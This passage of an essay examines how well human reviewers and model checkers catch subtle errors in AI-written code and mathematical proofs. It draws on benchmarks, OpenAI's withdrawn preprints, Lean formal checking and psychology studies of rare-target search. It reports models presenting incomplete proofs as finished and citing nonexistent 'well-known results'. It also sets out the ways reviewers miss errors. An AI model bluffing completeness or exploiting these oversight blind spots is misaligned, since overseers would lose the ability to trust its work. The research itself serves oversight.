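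Sabra and colleagues' broader conclusion, that better test performance isn't associated with better code, depends heavily on whether flagged issues are divided by lines of code or by passing tasks. Most of these issues concern style and maintainability. Among the five models, the higher the pass rate, the fewer issues per 1,000 lines, from 32.5 for the weakest model to 19.5 for Sonnet 4. The researchers emphasise issues per passing task, on which Sonnet 4 does worst, with 2.11. To calculate this, however, they divide all flagged issues, including those in failed solutions, by an estimate of how many tasks the model passed. They had tests for only two of their three sets of tasks, so the estimate assumes the same pass rate on the third.

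A reviewer may still prefer the older model's solutions. Sonnet 4 wrote 29% more code than the older model for the same tasks, with about a third as many comment lines. Finding each bug probably took longer, even if the bugs were as easy to recognize as before.

### Bugs that paid reviewers overlooked in 2024

McAleese and colleagues had programmers look for known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in review. To make the bugs hard to find, the contractors were supposed to confirm that a model reviewing the code missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, which they could run, and they could use reference manuals.

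Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper gives the catch rates only in a chart. The researchers attributed the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to short reviews. The contractors spent around fifty minutes on each example but made fewer comments than they did with a model's help. The researchers ranked missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, as the second reason and the difficulty of the bugs as the third.

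A reviewer who doesn't know a library may miss a mistake in how the code uses it, even if it is obvious to someone who does. If models write code for a wider range of libraries than any one programmer knows, reviewers will miss more bugs, even though a specialist in the relevant library would find them as easily as before.

CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, meaning those that earlier raters had reported. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones about 63% of the time for these bugs, compared with more than 80% for inserted bugs. These percentages measure raters' preferences, so they don't show what share of the bugs CriticGPT or the humans found.

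OpenAI's headline claim is that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, meaning that raters preferred the assisted person's critique in about 60% of comparisons. Assisted contractors also wrote substantially more complete critiques. They started from CriticGPT's comments and often deleted some, but they added their own less often. Perhaps CriticGPT had left little to add, or people were less inclined to look further when they already had a list.

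CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints, much more often than people did but less often than ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT removed some of these false alarms but let others through, so their rate fell between those of CriticGPT alone and people alone. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter. The longer ones caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms, and the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

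In an experiment with harder problems, researchers had ChatGPT attempt programming competition problems many times, until they had one solution to each that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which was which, without running either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and a critique from an early version of the critic didn't improve it significantly. This is fairly direct evidence that people find it harder to recognise errors on harder tasks. However, running the code would have settled the matter in seconds. The experiment also doesn't show that a stronger model's errors are subtler, because all the solutions came from ChatGPT.

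Most of the code in these experiments was a few dozen lines long, and none of it involved several files. Reviewing a change to a large project is different. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says methods like CriticGPT's weren't suitable for practical use and describes a later automatic reviewer that can search the whole project and run code. OpenAI presents both abilities as necessary, which suggests that many important bugs in real projects can't be found by reading only the changed lines, although it doesn't establish that such bugs have become more common.

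### Longer tasks and work that is harder to score

Current models attempt much larger jobs than the ones in these studies. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models are rapidly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and the new report adds tasks that would take people far longer. The exact horizons are uncertain because they depend on METR's estimates of human working time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026)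 calculated that a systematic error in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon given as 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. The rate of growth was much less sensitive to such errors.

When longer tasks produce more code, more bugs survive review even if no bug is harder to detect. Suppose that bugs occur at random, on average once per 1,000 lines, and that a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each one, however much code there is. The probability that at least one bug survives review in a change of L lines is then 1 − e^(−dLm), where d is the average number of bugs per line (0.001 here) and m is the probability of missing each bug (0.3).

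| | 200-line change | 4,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bugs | 0.2 | 4 |
| Chance that the reviewer finds at least one bug, if there are any | 72% | 96% |
| Chance that at least one bug remains after review | 6% | 70% |

The reviewer is more likely to recognise the long change as faulty because it offers more chances to notice a bug, so the catch rate rises when whole outputs are counted. But the long change is also far more likely to still contain a bug after all the known ones are fixed. Reviewers probably also read 4,000 lines less closely than 200, which would lead them to miss even more bugs. To find out whether a new model's bugs are subtler, researchers would have to compare changes of similar length and count individual bugs.

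METR's figures can't settle this, because its tasks mostly have answers that a program can score. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that the human times are for someone new to the job, such as a recent hire or an outside contractor, and that most jobs are less clearly specified than its tasks. The tasks therefore require little of the knowledge that a long-standing maintainer brings to a review.

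Kinniment and colleagues included some work that needs human judgement, and say in their title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers then scored. None of the designs were useful, according to Newsroom America. Scoring them took expert time, but the experts evidently had no trouble seeing that they fell short, so work that is hard to score automatically need not contain errors that specialists overlook.

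Errors may be harder to detect in long tasks that look finished. A model still fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and METR can tell which attempts failed because it has a way to check the answers. A company that gives a model a similar job without such a check has to find failures by reading the code, writing its own tests, or waiting for something to break.

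## Mathematicians checking proofs written by models

Nobody can run a proof written in ordinary language the way a programmer runs code, and one false step can invalidate the whole argument. Many proof problems also have no final answer to compare with a key, unlike grade-school maths problems such as those in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, so mathematicians have traditionally relied on an expert reading every step.

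### Proofs with one fatal gap

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five models current in late 2025 on 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science graded the roughly 1,360 proofs. The grading took more than 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which meant it was complete apart from minor gaps in the presentation.

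The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. In analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, many of the failed proofs scored 0.75. These had a sound structure and looked plausible, but contained a few subtle, fatal gaps, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 up to but not including 1, show the difference. At any single point their values shrink towards 0, which is pointwise convergence. But however high the power, points close enough to 1 still have values near 1, so the convergence isn't uniform. Several standard theorems require uniform convergence. A proof that applies one of them after establishing only pointwise convergence can be correct in every other line, so to catch the error the reader has to remember which kind the theorem needs.

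The published scores give a rough idea of whether a stronger model's failed proofs are closer to complete. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of the five models, passed on 86.4% of problems with an average score of 0.91. GPT-5 Pro passed on 76.8% with an average of 0.84. If passing proofs averaged 0.97 for both models, Gemini's failed proofs averaged about 0.53 and GPT-5 Pro's about 0.41. This would fit the claim that better models leave subtler errors, but the gap would disappear if Gemini's passing proofs averaged 0.99 instead, because its failed ones would then average only 0.40. A high score for a flawed proof also doesn't show that the flaw was hard to notice.

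*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 77 research-level mathematics problems, and its current version covers models up to GPT-5.4. Research mathematicians wrote the problems in their own fields and graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-5.4 completely solved 49% of the problems, made partial progress on 42% and made no progress on 9%. Models almost never reported being stuck, even on unsolved problems, so a reader can't count on an incomplete proof being labelled as one.

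Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common kind, appearing in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Every other kind appeared in well under 20%. About 10% of all answers showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept, which a specialist would presumably spot quickly. But the researchers found that mistakes were often hidden. A typical flawed proof contained a single false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier, and the model might justify it by citing a "well-known result". To catch this, a reader has to know the field well enough to doubt that the result exists.

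A correct final answer was only limited evidence that a proof was sound. Many of the problems came with smaller questions that a program could grade, and GPT-5.4 scored 75% on those. Across models, these scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the experts' grades for the proofs.

### How closely the experts agreed

Both benchmarks treat the experts' verdicts as the gold label. If the experts overlook a flaw, the proof counts as correct, so the results can't show what share of flaws experts catch. The closest available measure is how often two experts agree.

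Schmitt and colleagues found about 90% agreement on the scores in a small sample of answers that several people graded. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five people with experience of elite competitions grade 435 competition proofs by models from 2025. More than one person graded 41% of the proofs, and in 87.5% of those cases the scores were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 7. A 7 means a complete proof and a 6 means a small deduction, so two graders could be within one point of each other and still disagree about whether a proof had a flaw.

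Graders can also agree at a high rate while all missing the same errors. Suppose half of a set of proofs are flawed, graders never reject a sound proof, and each grader independently misses a share m of the flawed ones. Two graders will then disagree on 2m(1 − m) of the flawed proofs, and both will miss m² of them. If they disagree on 10% of all proofs, which is 20% of the flawed ones, each grader misses about 11% of the flawed proofs and both miss just over 1%. Their grades would then make an excellent gold label. But if some flaws are too subtle for any grader to see, the graders will agree on those proofs too, and these errors can't be detected from the agreement rate.

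Agreement between models has the same weakness. Schmitt and colleagues sometimes saw different models take the same false shortcut, so a user who compared their answers could get a false sense of consensus.

### Errors in new proofs of Euclid

Proofs of old theorems are easier to check than solutions to research problems because a trusted proof already exists. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had established by that point in the book. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, producing 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared them with the human proofs and flagged 29 as wrong. Two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, read the flagged proofs and confirmed that 26 were wrong. The three false alarms concerned two propositions about square numbers. The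 judge flagged these proofs for leaving out cubes, which the human proofs also cover.

An additional check of the geometry found 11 of the 26 errors. In these errors, each step looks sound by itself, but the steps make contradictory assumptions about where points or lines are. A reader who checks one step at a time could easily miss the contradiction. The errors were concentrated in difficult propositions. The human proofs of the propositions the model got wrong averaged 755 words, compared with 314 for the whole book.

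The model never failed on the same proposition in all three runs, so a reviewer could have found many of these errors by comparing several attempts. This result is more encouraging than Schmitt and colleagues' finding of shared shortcuts, though their problems were much harder.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each wrote one set of 465 proofs, and the AI judge found no errors in either set. Because the theorems are so elementary, the most likely explanation is that the newer models made fewer mistakes. But no expert checked their proofs, and the judge had instructions to accept borderline proofs, so the two sets could still contain some subtle errors.

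The study can't rule out overlooked errors in the older model's proofs either. Apart from the flagged proofs, the experts read only 18, from a group of 371 that took a different route from Euclid's, and found no errors in them. With a sample that small, the error rate in the group could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would mean more than 50 undetected errors.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models' style makes their proofs harder to read. About 40% of Opus 4.6's citations were to definitions and other basic principles, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The newer models' proofs cited about 2.6 times as many earlier results as the human proofs, so a reader has more connections to track. But the researchers didn't test this with readers, and the effect could go the other way, because a proof that justifies each small step from a definition leaves the reader fewer gaps to fill in.

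### Weaker models as proof checkers

Experts are scarce, so researchers increasingly have models check proofs. If a weaker model could reliably check a stronger one's work, subtle errors would matter less, because developers could use a checker they already understood and trusted.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared how well four smaller open models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged model-written proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed proofs a checker rejects and the share of sound proofs it accepts, ranged from 76.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini. The smaller models rejected sound proofs about as often as the larger ones, but accepted on average 13 percentage points more of the flawed ones. They were also less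 likely to give the same verdict when they judged the same proof three times.

The researchers identified two typical ways a checker missed an error. It either repeated the faulty reasoning and declared it valid, or filled a gap with its own argument and credited that argument to the proof. A human expert could plausibly make the second mistake too, since experienced readers are used to supplying steps that an author has left out. One of the researchers' remedies was to ask the checker to repair the proof first and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

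GPT-OSS-120B caught nearly all of 140 errors when given 12 specialised instructions, counting an error as caught if at least one instruction led the model to it. With the strictest single instruction, it caught 108. But some of these instructions led the model to reject over a third of sound proofs, so Naik and colleagues turned to voting. Their final method checks each proof 12 times and accepts it if at least 8 checks are favourable. If the checks were independent, and each had a 40% chance of accepting a flawed proof and an 85% chance of accepting a sound one, voting would accept about 6% of flawed proofs and reject about 2% of sound ones. In practice, voting raised balanced accuracy by at most 9 percentage points, presumably because a model tends to miss the same errors whatever the instruction. That was still enough for the smallest Qwen model to match the large models on some of the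 tests.

This is good evidence that cheap models can check competition proofs nearly as well as expensive ones. It is weaker evidence that a model can check work beyond its own ability, because the study varied the strength of the checker but not of the model that wrote the proofs. Even strong checkers had difficulty with the university-level proofs in QEDBench. The table gives results for three of the seven models that graded them. Figures marked with an asterisk are inferred from the overall pass rates.

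| Checker | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Flawed share of approved proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 9%* | 17%* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18%* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 2%* | 27%* |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but only because the valid proofs it rejected partly offset the flawed ones it accepted. Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although the correlation was weak.

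Ma and colleagues found that o3 overrated competition proofs by an average of 0.92 points out of 7 when it had only general grading instructions. The bias almost disappeared when o3 had a reference solution and a marking scheme. New mathematical results come with neither, so tests that supply them will make automatic checking look more reliable than it is for research.

### The withdrawals of October 2026

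On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

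A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. It is only one character, but it can invalidate an argument that needs two quantities to cancel, since a − a is zero and a + a usually isn't. The withdrawn work included a manuscript on Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain features of a geometric space must come from smaller shapes that polynomial equations can describe. The manuscript's file name contains the date 18 September. If the model finished it that day, the flaw had existed for at least 19 days, although outside readers had less than a day to find it.

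OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to the collection. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that the company added an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. The revisions included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation. The article doesn't identify who found the sign error, so it isn't clear whether a human reader or another automatic check caught it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would correct errors quickly where it could and withdraw papers where it couldn't.

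The changes affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is not an error rate, because an outdated citation doesn't make a theorem false, and one day is far too short for experts to read hundreds of research papers. Counting papers is also misleading when they depend on one another, as these three did. If each paper independently has a 2% chance of containing a fatal error, and one paper relies on ten others, there is about a 20% chance that it or at least one of those ten contains a fatal error (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20).

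Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the model received about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt. A mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doubted that all the results had been properly checked. It is useful that OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model attempted, because a set of successes can look very different once readers know how many attempts failed. When the company published ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve. Even the October figure of about 4,000 doesn't show how many convincing but wrong proofs the company found and discarded before publication.

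Checking such a release takes a lot of expert time. Many of the proofs came with versions that the program Lean can check, but others didn't, as Constantin notes. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to read each paper without a Lean version, every hundred such papers would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, and the readers would have to come from many specialities. A campaign group of mathematicians complained that nobody had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reposted its statement.

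Human mathematicians make similar mistakes. In November 2002, Terasoma announced a proof about Weil classes in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles* and withdrew it ten days later because of a fatal mistake. Other errors last much longer. Quanta Magazine describes an influential 1996 paper which asserted that a certain mathematical object couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong, because an AI-generated proof has since produced the object. These cases show that errors found within days are a poor guide to the errors that remain, since some of those may take decades to surface. Neither case gives an error rate for human papers, so they can't show whether models do better or worse.

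### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

In formal proof checking, a program rather than an expert checks each step of a proof. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. Mathematicians use Lean more widely than any other program of this kind. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem that formal checking addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

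Lean rejects a subtle false step as easily as an obvious one. Confusing pointwise with uniform convergence, appealing to a "well-known result" that doesn't exist, or getting a sign wrong would all leave a step that doesn't follow. The withdrawn argument therefore can't have had a complete formal proof. OpenAI had warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

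Lean also lets people check a proof that they don't fully understand. Lean (2026) recounts how the Fields medallist Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. Johan Commelin led a team that formalised the proof, which needed only minor corrections. The team used the program as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without understanding all of it. In this case the reviewers didn't need as much expertise as the author, which would help with checking proofs from models that are better at mathematics than most readers.

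Formalising a proof used to take too long to be practical for most research. Gonzalez and colleagues still cited this as a reason to study ordinary proofs, but the time required has since fallen quickly. The link blog skybrian quotes a mathematician who had thought in 2025 that formalising global class field theory, a large body of number theory, was a fantasy. On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to produce a complete formal version of a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The formal version assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

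A person still has to check that condition, among other things. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or add an extra assumption, although it can list both on request. It is harder to check that the formal theorem means what its authors claim. For example, Lean's usual subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean can therefore prove that (a − b)(b − a) = 0 for all natural numbers a and b, because one of the two differences is always 0. In ordinary arithmetic the statement is false, since 3 and 5 give −4. The formal proof is correct, but someone who read the formula as ordinary arithmetic would believe something false.

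The earlier formula for tested code, e(1 − t)m, where t is the share of errors that an automatic check catches, helps show how this changes the reviewer's job. For false steps in a complete formal proof, t is 1, so none escape, however subtle they are. For a theorem that doesn't mean what its authors intended, t is 0, so only people who read the statement can catch the error. If developers reward models for proofs that pass Lean, mistranslated statements could become a larger share of the remaining errors, just as faults that tests don't reveal can in code.

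Checking the formal statement is still much less work than reading the whole proof, since the statement and its new definitions may take up one page and the proof a hundred. For a famous conjecture, many people will already have examined the formal version. The risk of a mistranslation is greater for a new theorem that a model has both formulated and proved, because there may be no earlier version to compare it with. Nobody seems to have measured how often mathematicians catch mistranslated statements. Researchers could do so by altering the formal versions of known theorems and asking mathematicians to find the ones that no longer match. Trying small cases would often help the mathematicians, as it does with 3 and 5.

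## Reviewers when errors become rare

As a model improves, the people who check its work meet fewer errors, even if each error is as easy to see as before. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 system card, a safety document published with the model in 2023, that errors may become more dangerous as models become more truthful. People who keep finding correct answers may check them less. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people who look for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours on X-rays.

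### Rare targets in images

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in simulated baggage images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Participants missed far fewer targets in total when targets were rare, though. In 1,000 images, they would miss 35 of 500 targets if half of the images contained one, and 3 of 10 if only 1% did. Even someone who missed all 10 would miss fewer than 35. Rarity is more of a concern when a model improves only moderately. If its error rate halves and reviewers' miss rate doubles, they miss just as many errors as before.

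Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancers were common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. The images were the same, so subtler tumours can't explain the difference. But the radiologists may have tried harder in a special session, so rarity may not explain all of it.

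People can also overlook one rare kind of target while finding more common ones. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity. If the effect also applies to text, a developer who nearly eliminates one kind of error may make reviewers worse at noticing it, even if many other errors remain.

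### A stricter threshold or a weaker ability

A reviewer may miss more errors because they have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, or because they now need more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion of an output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for correct outputs and d′ for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects an output when suspicion exceeds a threshold k. The miss rate is then Φ(k − d′) and the false rejection rate is Φ(−k), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

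| | Ability (d′) | Threshold (k) | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Stricter threshold | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Weaker ability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The miss rate rises to 50% in both cases, and only the false rejection rate distinguishes them. A reviewer with a strict threshold can catch more errors by objecting to anything doubtful, but will also make more false rejections. A reviewer whose ability has declined needs more time, knowledge or attention instead.

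Rarity mostly affects people's threshold for calling an item a target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that it changed this threshold and how soon people gave up looking, but not d′, which measures how well they distinguish targets from other items. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to call an item a target (a standardised difference of 1.8), but their ability to distinguish targets didn't reliably change (0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in threshold, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift could be smaller.

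A stricter threshold can be a sensible response to rare errors. If a share p of outputs is wrong, a threshold of d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ minimizes mistaken verdicts. With d′ = 2, this threshold is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and about 2.1 when 10% are. In the second case, the reviewer misses 54% of the errors but still makes the fewest mistaken verdicts overall.

This calculation treats a miss and a false rejection as equally bad. If a miss is R times as bad, the best threshold becomes d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(pR))/d′. A reviewer who considers a miss nine times as bad should therefore keep the threshold at 1 when 10% of outputs are wrong. Paying reviewers by their share of correct verdicts gives them a reason to let rare errors through.

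### Recruiters with better and worse advice

People may also put in less effort when they expect few errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a simple model. Suppose that checking a recommendation guarantees the right decision, but the reviewer minds the effort as much as a 20% chance of being wrong. The reviewer will check a tool that is right 75% of the time, so every decision will be correct. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the reviewer will accept its recommendations unchecked, and only 85% of decisions will be correct.

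To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide which applicants had the mathematical ability for a software job, and their answers were checked against the applicants' scores on an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI advice, and the rest had advice from one of three tools, which were about 75%, about 85% or 100% accurate. Recruiters with a tool knew how accurate it was and practised with it first. The analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

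| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy including confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool clearly took longer than those with the 85% tool. But the 85% group took about as long as people without AI, so the difference seems to come from the weaker tool making recruiters more careful than usual, rather than the better one making them much less careful. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, another measure of effort, didn't differ significantly.

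The evidence that the weaker tool led to better decisions is thin. The difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the difference on the scale that includes confidence is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's retelling, in which recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than recruiters with none. In Dell'Acqua's results, they did slightly better, though not significantly. They would have done better still by always following the tool, which was right 85% of the time.

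The averages also allow a rough estimate of how many of the tools' errors recruiters accepted. If a recruiter follows a share f of the advice and gets a share y of decisions right, and the tool's accuracy is a, the recruiter follows wrong advice in (f + 1 − a − y)/2 of all decisions. Dividing this by the tool's error rate, 1 − a, shows that recruiters accepted about half of the 85% tool's errors but only about 5% of the 75% tool's. Recruiters also overrode correct advice more often with the weaker tool (31% against 22%).

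Ten extra seconds can hardly explain such a large gap. The two tools made different errors, and the weaker tool's may have been more obvious. The weaker tool may also have rejected too many applicants while recruiters liked to invite most of them, in which case they would have overridden its errors without noticing anything wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people overlook the same error more often when it comes from a better tool.

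### What people do after seeing errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors affect people's willingness to use a tool. In a preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for each diagram it got right.

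The average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the best bid is $0.50 times the expected chance of success, so these bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The success rate that participants had seen fell much further, from 90% to 50%. The bids may also reflect some participants' aversion to risk or doubts that they could write a good prompt, but they suggest that people adjust their reliance by less than the errors would justify.

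Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. The bids were $0.23 for simple diagrams and $0.25 for complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who rarely read or watched anything about AI seemed to react more strongly to failures on simple diagrams, and only after five errors. So the errors on easy questions that Zhou and colleagues found won't necessarily make users more suspicious.

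Participants in this experiment saw every error, whereas users of a language model learn only about the errors they notice. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and its user catches a third of the errors, the model will seem to be wrong 10% of the time. Subtle errors could therefore make people trust a model too much. The effect on checking is less clear, since someone can be eager to use a tool and still inspect everything it produces.

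### Planted errors and other remedies

Making people search more carefully has proved difficult. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find rare targets. It added short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

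Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got better results by planting extra targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more images with a T and pointed out the T after each response. Students then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, planting increased the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%, mainly because people were more likely to look at the target.

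The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O but the planted images contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. Planting invented citations in model answers may therefore help reviewers spot invented citations but not missing premises. The planted errors would have to resemble those the current model makes, which is difficult if nobody has noticed some of the model's errors yet.

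Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Planted errors would serve the same purpose in text, because whoever planted them knows the right verdict and can calculate what share reviewers catch. The extra work depends on how common errors should seem. If 2% of outputs are wrong, adding about 9 outputs with planted errors to every 100 raises the share to 10%, while adding 96 raises it to half. Someone must also remove the planted errors before anyone uses the text.

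A second reviewer may work as well as planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on second readers as mixed and note the expense. Another approach is to give people false feedback, such as telling them they missed targets that weren't there. This can make them more willing to report targets, but reviewers misled this way would probably also reject more correct work.

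### From images and job applications to text

Reviewers of text usually don't learn straight away whether a verdict was right, and this could change how the rarity of errors affects their judgment. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. With feedback after every answer, people became stricter about what they called blue. Without feedback they became less strict, perhaps because they noticed how rarely they were saying "blue" and tried to compensate. Earlier research found that people also became less strict about what they called unethical when they judged proposed scientific experiments, a task much closer to reviewing text.

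A reviewer without feedback might therefore respond to a better model by objecting more often to trivial or imaginary faults, rather than by missing more real ones. But in visual search, Caruso and colleagues found that people generally became stricter about what they counted as a target even without feedback, though less so than with it. It isn't clear which pattern people would follow when proofreading a long answer.

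Many of the error rates in earlier sections are also higher than the share of images that contained targets in the search experiments, which was mostly 2 to 5%. Even the best model in *QEDBench* failed on nearly 14% of its problems. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, each percentage-point drop in how often targets appeared added about 0.05 to the shift in threshold. By that estimate, the threshold would shift by 0.8 less if the error rate fell from 50% to 20% than if it fell from 50% to 5%.

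Some causes of missed targets may carry over to reviewing better than others. People who press the "no target" key hundreds of times can start pressing it automatically, which is less likely when a reviewer has to write comments. Mind wandering is a more plausible problem for readers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider it the main reason people miss rare targets, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

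Studies of model-written text don't always separate the rarity of errors from other changes. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and other surface features, and let more well-written errors pass. But the tasks and rating forms changed between rounds, so we can infer little from the result about how often the evaluators expected to find an error.

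Kirchner and colleagues held the share of wrong solutions constant at half, so rarer errors can't explain why their contractors' judgements got worse. But reviewers have good reason to stay alert when half the solutions are wrong, whereas someone using a strong model may read dozens of correct answers before a wrong one.

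## Raters who are helped by an AI

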